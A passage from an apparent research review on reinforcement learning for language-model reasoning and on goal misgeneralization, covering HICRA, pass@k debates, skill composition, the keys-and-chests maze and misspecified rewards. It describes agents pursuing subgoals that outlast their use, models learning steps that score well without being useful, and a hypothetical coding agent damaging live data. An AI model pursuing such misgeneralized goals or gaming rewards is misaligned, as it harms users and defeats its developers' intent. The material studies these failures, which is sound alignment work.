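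Entropy here measures the variety of phrases, and is higher when a model spreads its use over more of them. A model that used two phrases equally often would score 1 bit, and one that used eight equally often would score 3 bits. The pattern varied between models. The first phase was short or absent in the stronger ones, and in Llama the variety of phrases rose only after a change of direction. Another language model classified the causes of wrong answers, and by its classification planning errors fell more than other errors.

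If planning is what limits the later phase, giving it more credit should help. The researchers' method, HICRA, starts from a simple version of the advantage, the reward minus the group's average, and changes it for planning tokens only:

new advantage = A + 0.2 × |A|

With 4 correct attempts out of 16, a planning token in a correct attempt gets 0.90 instead of 0.75, and one in a wrong attempt gets −0.20 instead of −0.25. The next table averages the reported scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

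| Model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | HICRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3 | 72.7 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode off | 45.8 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 29.4 | 44.6 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 27.4 | 38.5 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.8 | 22.5 | 23.0 |

HICRA had a higher average score than GRPO with every model, although with Llama the gain was tiny and two of the six scores fell. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the existing method ORZ, which gives planning phrases no special weight, averaged 42.0 and matched HICRA's score on four of the six benchmarks. The results do not show that giving planning tokens extra weight is the only way to obtain these gains over GRPO.

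HICRA also favours planning phrases regardless of whether they help. Suppose one such phrase appears in all 16 attempts, of which 4 are correct. Under the simple version of GRPO, the encouragement from the correct attempts (4 × 0.75 = 3) balances the discouragement from the wrong ones (12 × 0.25 = 3). Under HICRA the totals are 3.6 and 2.4, so the phrase becomes more common. This built-in preference may directly produce part of the extra variety observed with HICRA.

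### From planning phrases to a hierarchy

Wang and colleagues write that reinforcement learning rediscovers a hierarchy that the models had already absorbed from human-written solutions. By their account, the study is evidence that rewarding correct answers makes a model use inherited structure more effectively. An agent that began without human examples might not develop the same structure.

A planning phrase also doesn't show that the model is following a plan. A model might write "let's consider the case" because such phrases often precede good solutions in its training text, and the calculation that follows might have been the same without it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examined this problem for written reasoning in general. For one measure, it cut off the reasoning at successive points and checked how much the model's predicted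 answer changed. If the answer stays the same with most of the reasoning missing, the missing part did little to determine it. The paper concludes that rewarding final answers is not enough to ensure that the written reasoning affects the answer.

Interventions like those on the Sokoban agent would test for subgoals better than counting phrases, even over the whole course of training. Researchers could interrupt a solution, replace "first find the radius" with a different but equally reasonable subgoal, and see whether the rest of the solution follows the new one. That could show that the model uses a subgoal, but showing a hierarchy would also require evidence of reusable units and a higher-level choice among them, as in Kobayashi and colleagues' system.

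### Creating abilities or selecting them

Wang and colleagues' explanation is part of a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. A model with a small chance of solving a problem looks poor when k is 1 but may look excellent when k is large. An invented example with two problems shows how training can improve one score and worsen the other:

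| | Chance of solving problem 1 | Chance of solving problem 2 | Pass@1, average | Pass@256, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the original models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

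The researchers read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them, so the model was not just guessing. The trained model's solutions were also among those the original model was most likely to write, although the researchers tested this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions did solve problems that its original version could not.

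Some evidence for the selection view comes from methods that involve no further training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes work by Karan and Du, who drew solutions from a sharpened version of the original model's probabilities. Sharpening raises each probability to a power and rescales the results. With a power of 4, for example, two solutions with probabilities of 60% and 40% would move to 84% and 16%. On a standard set of mathematics problems, this method came close to the results of GRPO. The same paper notes that models already have habits of checking and backtracking before reinforcement learning. Its subtitle describes what reinforcement learning adds as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", but the paper treats the larger dispute as unsettled.

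In terms of the coverage theorems, much of the exploration happens before reinforcement learning, because the original model, trained to predict text, already produces correct solutions often enough for the reward to reinforce them. This supports the exploration claim only in a weak sense. Nobody supplied subgoals during reinforcement learning, but the human solutions in the original training text contained many.

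Yue and colleagues' results also have limits. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so "already present" is a matter of degree. The researchers acknowledge that random typing would eventually solve every problem, but stress that the original models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts. They studied models available in early 2025, with up to 32 billion parameters, and leave open whether much more training, or interaction over many turns, would change the result. Increasing the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 narrowed the gap slightly.

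### How sharper steps can add up to a new ability

The two views are easier to reconcile when a solution has many steps, because a model may be able to do each step and still almost never complete the whole solution. Suppose a problem takes 30 independent steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the long problem 21% of the time.

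*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument for the creation view. It proposes that reinforcement learning makes the model better at small tasks it can already solve, and that these skills then combine into complex solutions absent from the original model. Other studies in controlled settings have also found that pass@k improves after training, contrary to the pattern Yue and colleagues reported.

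*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines how models combine such pieces in Countdown. It represents each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations that the model could reuse. In (a + b) × (c − d), the two branches are the same size, while in a − (b + (c × d)), most of the operations are in the right-hand branch. After training by reinforcement learning alone, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on, and problems whose solutions had tree shapes they had not seen. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable when most of the operations were in the right-hand branch. This suggests that the models learned reusable parts, although it does not show that they chose the parts before calculating.

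Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a model will learn to combine skills it learned separately. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills and tested them on problems that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills was often above 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed to combine them. A paper by Lifan Yuan and others concluded instead that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

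*Select and Improve* (2026) reports the most informative experiment from that year, which controlled what the models had learned before reinforcement learning. Each problem was a chain of calculations in which each step used the previous result. All the models had learned the individual calculations from examples, and some had also seen chains of two. Reinforcement learning then trained them on chains of three to five. The models that had seen chains of two improved substantially on the longer ones, but the others did not improve at all, even though they had learned every calculation the problems required.

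The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan's result and suggests that the answer depends on the setting. Its result is similar to the one from Ran-Milo and colleagues' chain task, where training also needed some easy examples. A model that never carries a result from one part to the next will rarely solve a chain of three, so it has few successes to learn from. A few two-part examples may be enough for it to start learning.

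Developers can also build the combination into the problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems into pairs, so that the model needed the answer to the first in order to solve the second. The next table shows average accuracy on chains of three problems, which were longer than any in training:

| Model size, in billions of parameters | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
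| 4 | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The first answer in each pair is an intermediate result that the model must reach, and the paper describes the effect as implicit supervision of the process. This requires no separate reward. But the developers chose where to separate the two parts, so the model did not have to discover a useful subgoal itself.

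*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills was not always enough for combined tasks. Together, these experiments suggest that a reward for the final answer can extend a model's ability to work through intermediate steps well beyond the examples it started with. There is much weaker evidence that such a reward can produce this ability in a model that has none, and the clearest test found no improvement.

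### Longer tasks and rewards for single steps

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem in moments, but an agent that writes software or does research may work for hours, using tools and dealing with unexpected results, before anyone can judge its work. If each attempt at a task takes eight hours, a group of 16 attempts uses 128 hours of agent time and produces only 16 rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* gives slow evaluation as the reason DeepSeek had not applied reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering.

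Developers can add information by rewarding individual steps. A process reward model is a network trained to judge each step of a solution. Yang and colleagues describe two sources for the judgements it learns from: people can mark the steps by hand, or a program can finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often the answer is correct. The second method derives step rewards from outcomes alone, as Jia and colleagues' method does, but one study in the survey found that it often produces worse labels than people do. With either method, the model being trained is no longer rewarded only at the end. It may also learn to write steps that score well without being useful, which is the risk that led DeepSeek to avoid trained judges.

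Breaking the work into steps may matter more in these tasks than in Countdown. As an example, *Compositional Reasoning* describes an agent that must search a database, check the weather and update a calendar, where the result of each step determines the next. The paper recommends training on whole sequences whose results a program can verify, instead of on separate skills.

Outsiders can tell whether an agent learned to set subgoals from a reward for the final result only if its developer discloses how it was trained. The agent might instead divide a long task into parts because it was trained on human examples, because its prompt included an instruction to do so, or because it was rewarded for finishing parts of the work. DeepSeek published its reward rules and prompt for R1-Zero, so outsiders can rule out some of these explanations.

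## Keys, chests and subgoals that outlast their use

An agent may pursue an implicit subgoal only while it helps with the final goal, or keep pursuing it after it stops helping. The agent in the key-and-door room fetches the key because this raises its expected reward. If the door were already open, an agent that valued the key only as a way to leave would walk past it, while one that had learned to value keys in themselves would fetch it anyway. As long as the door is locked in every training episode, the two agents behave identically. The interventions on the Sokoban agent showed that its plans guide its behaviour, but not whether it would drop a subgoal that no longer helped.

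### The maze experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the question with a maze game that Matthew Barnett had suggested in 2019. The agent picks up a key by walking over it and opens a chest by reaching it with a key, which uses up the key. It earns a reward for every chest it opens and nothing for keys. Collecting keys is therefore an unrewarded subgoal, although the game doesn't have a single reward at the end.

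The agents trained for 200 million steps on randomly generated mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and were then tested on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The rules and the reward stayed the same. The agents still navigated the mazes, but they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys an agent is holding, and occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these pictures instead of opening the remaining chests.

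Langosco and colleagues plotted the average reward, which was much lower in the test mazes than in training. They did not report how often the agents collected surplus keys.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the game with fixed numbers of keys and chests:

| | Few-key mazes | Many-key mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 3 | 10 |
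| Chests | 10 | 3 |
| Most chests an agent can open | 3 | 3 |

Agents trained on different mixtures of few-key and many-key mazes were tested on many-key mazes. Those that had very rarely seen many-key mazes in training earned less reward and carried more keys on average. The same agents did well in few-key mazes, so they had not simply failed to learn the game.

### Two rules that earn the same reward

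A short calculation shows why training on few-key mazes doesn't prevent this. Suppose an agent estimates how much reward another key will bring. It might learn that keys are always valuable, or that they are valuable only while it has fewer keys than there are chests left. Ignoring the discount, the two rules give these estimates:

| Situation | Keys in hand | Chests left | Actual value of another key | "Always valuable" | "Valuable while chests remain" |
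|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-key maze, at the start | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Few-key maze, one key left to find | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Many-key maze, at the start | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Many-key maze, three keys found | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In a few-key maze, the agent never holds more than three keys, and at least eight chests remain until it uses the last key. The two rules therefore always lead to the same moves and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the more accurate rule. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever aim is easier, for example because it depends on simpler features or because the agent achieves it more often. The first rule is simpler because the agent can ignore the number of chests.

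Even in a many-key maze, the reward may only weakly discourage collecting unneeded keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 and limited each episode to 128 steps. Suppose an agent with three keys could open the three chests after 5, 10 and 15 steps, for a return of 2.97. If it first spent 60 steps collecting the other seven keys, its return would be 2.80, or 6% less. If a tenth of the training mazes were like this, the mistake would lower the average return by only about 0.6%. A 120-step detour would reduce the return much more, to 0.88, because the agent would have time to open only one chest.

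Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds a policy whose average return is within 0.05 of the best possible. If at most 5% of the training levels distinguish the intended goal from a substitute, a policy that always pursues the substitute can still fall within that margin. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such a policy.

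### A new goal or an uncorrected rule

Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but appears to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. On this reading, the agent first collected keys in order to open chests, and later collected them as a goal in its own right.

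A more modest reading is that the network learned a rule such as "go to a key if there is one, and otherwise go to a chest". This rule worked in every training maze, and the agent kept following it when conditions changed. Langosco and colleagues define an agent's goal by its behaviour, so their description is compatible with this reading. They also say they have not shown that the agent learned to optimise internally.

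The researchers propose a formal test of whether behaviour is directed at a goal. It compares how probable a path would be for an agent heading for some location with how probable it would be for a simple device that reacts only to what is directly in front of it. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability that paths to a goal's former location came from a goal-directed agent, and a 7% probability for paths that mostly wandered at random. The researchers constructed these paths themselves to imitate different kinds of failure. The test would probably also classify "walk to the nearest key" as goal-directed, because following that rule requires more information than the device has, so it cannot distinguish between the two readings.

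Another of their experiments suggests that a trained agent may not have one consistent goal. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. The agent's network has one output for choosing actions, called the policy, and another for estimating value. The estimated value was highest at the wall, whether or not the coin was there, but the policy favoured moving right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

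A better test for keys and chests would separate the goal of collecting as many keys as possible from the rule of walking to the nearest one. The experimenter could place one key nearby and five together further away in the opposite direction, and end the episode before the agent could collect them all. An agent following the rule would take the single key, while an agent pursuing the goal should head for the cluster. The experimenter would have to try many unfamiliar layouts, because the agent might have learned a rule about clusters. If it kept finding effective new ways to get useless keys, including ways that left it with fewer chests, the case that it had a new goal would be much stronger.

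An intervention could test whether the agent pursues keys only to open chests. Researchers would look for activations that represent the number of chests left, change them to represent zero, and see whether the agent stopped collecting keys. If it did, the subgoal would depend on whether any chests remained. If the network did not represent the number of chests, or the change had no effect, the agent would be pursuing keys regardless of how many chests were left. Neither team ran this experiment.

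The distinction matters for predicting how agents will behave as they become more capable. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment and a learned model of reward. A better environment model usually reduces mistakes, but if the reward model is wrong, it can make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. With better planning, an agent that wanted keys for their own sake would get better at collecting them, but an agent following a fixed rule would not necessarily improve.

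### Whether more varied training removes the effect

More varied training can greatly reduce the effect if it includes enough levels in which the two aims conflict. The amount needed depends on the task. The next table adds two games from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, in which a mouse earns a reward for finding cheese:

| Task | Aim that training failed to rule out | Share of conflicting levels |
|---|---|---|
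| CoinRun | Reaching the right-hand end | 2% greatly reduced the failures |
| Cheese usually in one corner | Reaching the corner | About 10% needed |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Reaching the dish | About 1% needed |
| Keys and chests | Collecting surplus keys | About 10% needed |

Replacing one kind of training maze with the other is not enough, because agents that trained only on many-key mazes did not do well in few-key mazes.

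Waiting for rare levels to turn up by chance is inefficient, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that search for levels where the agent has high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return. An agent that collects too many keys has little regret in mazes with few keys but more in mazes with many. These methods keep the levels with the highest regret and train the agent on them again. The most flexible method also makes altered copies of those levels.

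The researchers prove that if a policy's worst regret over all possible levels is within ε of the minimum, its return under any mixture of those levels is within ε of the best. This guarantee applies to an ideal training method that finds such a policy, and assumes the agent can observe everything relevant about the level.

The results depended on how the program calculated regret. When another program worked out the exact best return for each maze, the most flexible method prevented the problem even if only one original training maze in 100,000 had many keys. But when the program used the agent's highest return so far in a maze to estimate the best possible return, the same method did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training. Many-key mazes have few chests, so the agent seldom does well in them by chance, and its highest return underestimates what is possible. The program therefore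 calculates little regret for the mazes the agent needs to practise.

In another test, the program could change the numbers of keys and chests when it copied a maze. It then created many-key mazes even when the original training set had none, which could prevent the problem. However, the designers already knew which feature had to vary. In a less familiar task, they might not know which subgoal would outlast its use. Self-play similarly missed the ring positions that defeated KataGo.

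### When the reward treats a means as an end

In keys and chests, the agent learned the wrong aim even though the reward was correct. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) studied a case in which the reward itself includes a small bonus for an intermediate step. The danger of explicitly rewarding a subgoal is that the agent may pursue it as an end in itself.

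Their example has a common state, an intermediate state and a final goal. With numbers chosen for illustration, the agent spends an average of 98 steps in the common state before it reaches the intermediate one, where each step gives a reward of -1. From there it can stay or move on to the final goal, which gives a reward of 100 and sends it back to the common state. A full round takes 100 steps on average and gives a total reward of 99, or 0.99 per step.

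Now suppose the designers mistakenly give a reward of 5 for each step in the intermediate state instead of a penalty of 1. A full round yields 105, or 1.05 per step, but staying in the intermediate state yields 5 per step, so an agent that maximises this reward never leaves. Under the reward the designers intended, it loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result, even though the mistaken reward was only a twentieth of the reward for the goal.

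The failure requires a final goal that the agent can reach only occasionally and an intermediate state that it can occupy any number of times. Reward shaping that rewards the agent only for changes in score between states avoids this particular failure.

Rewards learned from people's choices can have the same fault. People often choose an option for what it will lead to, such as eating vegetables they dislike for their health. A standard method for learning rewards assumes that people compare only the rewards within the short sequences they are shown. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also consider later consequences, this method can learn the value function instead of the reward. It would then reward the agent for reaching promising states as though they were ends in themselves. Their proof that slight confusion of this kind leads to the worst result covers only the three-state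 example, although they expect similar failures in more complex environments.

### Larger models and changed conditions

There is much less evidence on larger models. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained small networks in grid worlds, so their results do not show whether a large model rewarded for final outcomes develops aims that persist after they stop being useful.

An older example involves the language model Gopher, which generated redundant questions in a task it learned from a few examples in its prompt, evaluating expressions. The post *more examples of goal misgeneralization* cites this case to argue that the problem can occur in any learning system, with or without reinforcement learning. A redundant question resembles a surplus key because questions are a means of getting the information needed for an answer. But Gopher may only have imitated the pattern of its examples, and its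 behaviour alone cannot rule that out. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* also mentions a possible case of goal misgeneralization in InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, which gave competent answers to questions about committing crimes. The paper calls this example speculative.

Learned subgoals of this kind can be very useful during training. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work showing that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a substitute for it. But these subgoals can do harm when conditions change. For example, a programming agent might learn to run every available test because doing so always improved its results in training, and could then cause damage in a project where running a test alters live data.

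Developers can look for such habits by adding training episodes in which a familiar intermediate step is possible but useless or counterproductive, and checking whether the agent skips it. If they cannot create such episodes, they need another safeguard. Researchers have studied one in which the agent detects unfamiliar situations and asks an expert what to do.
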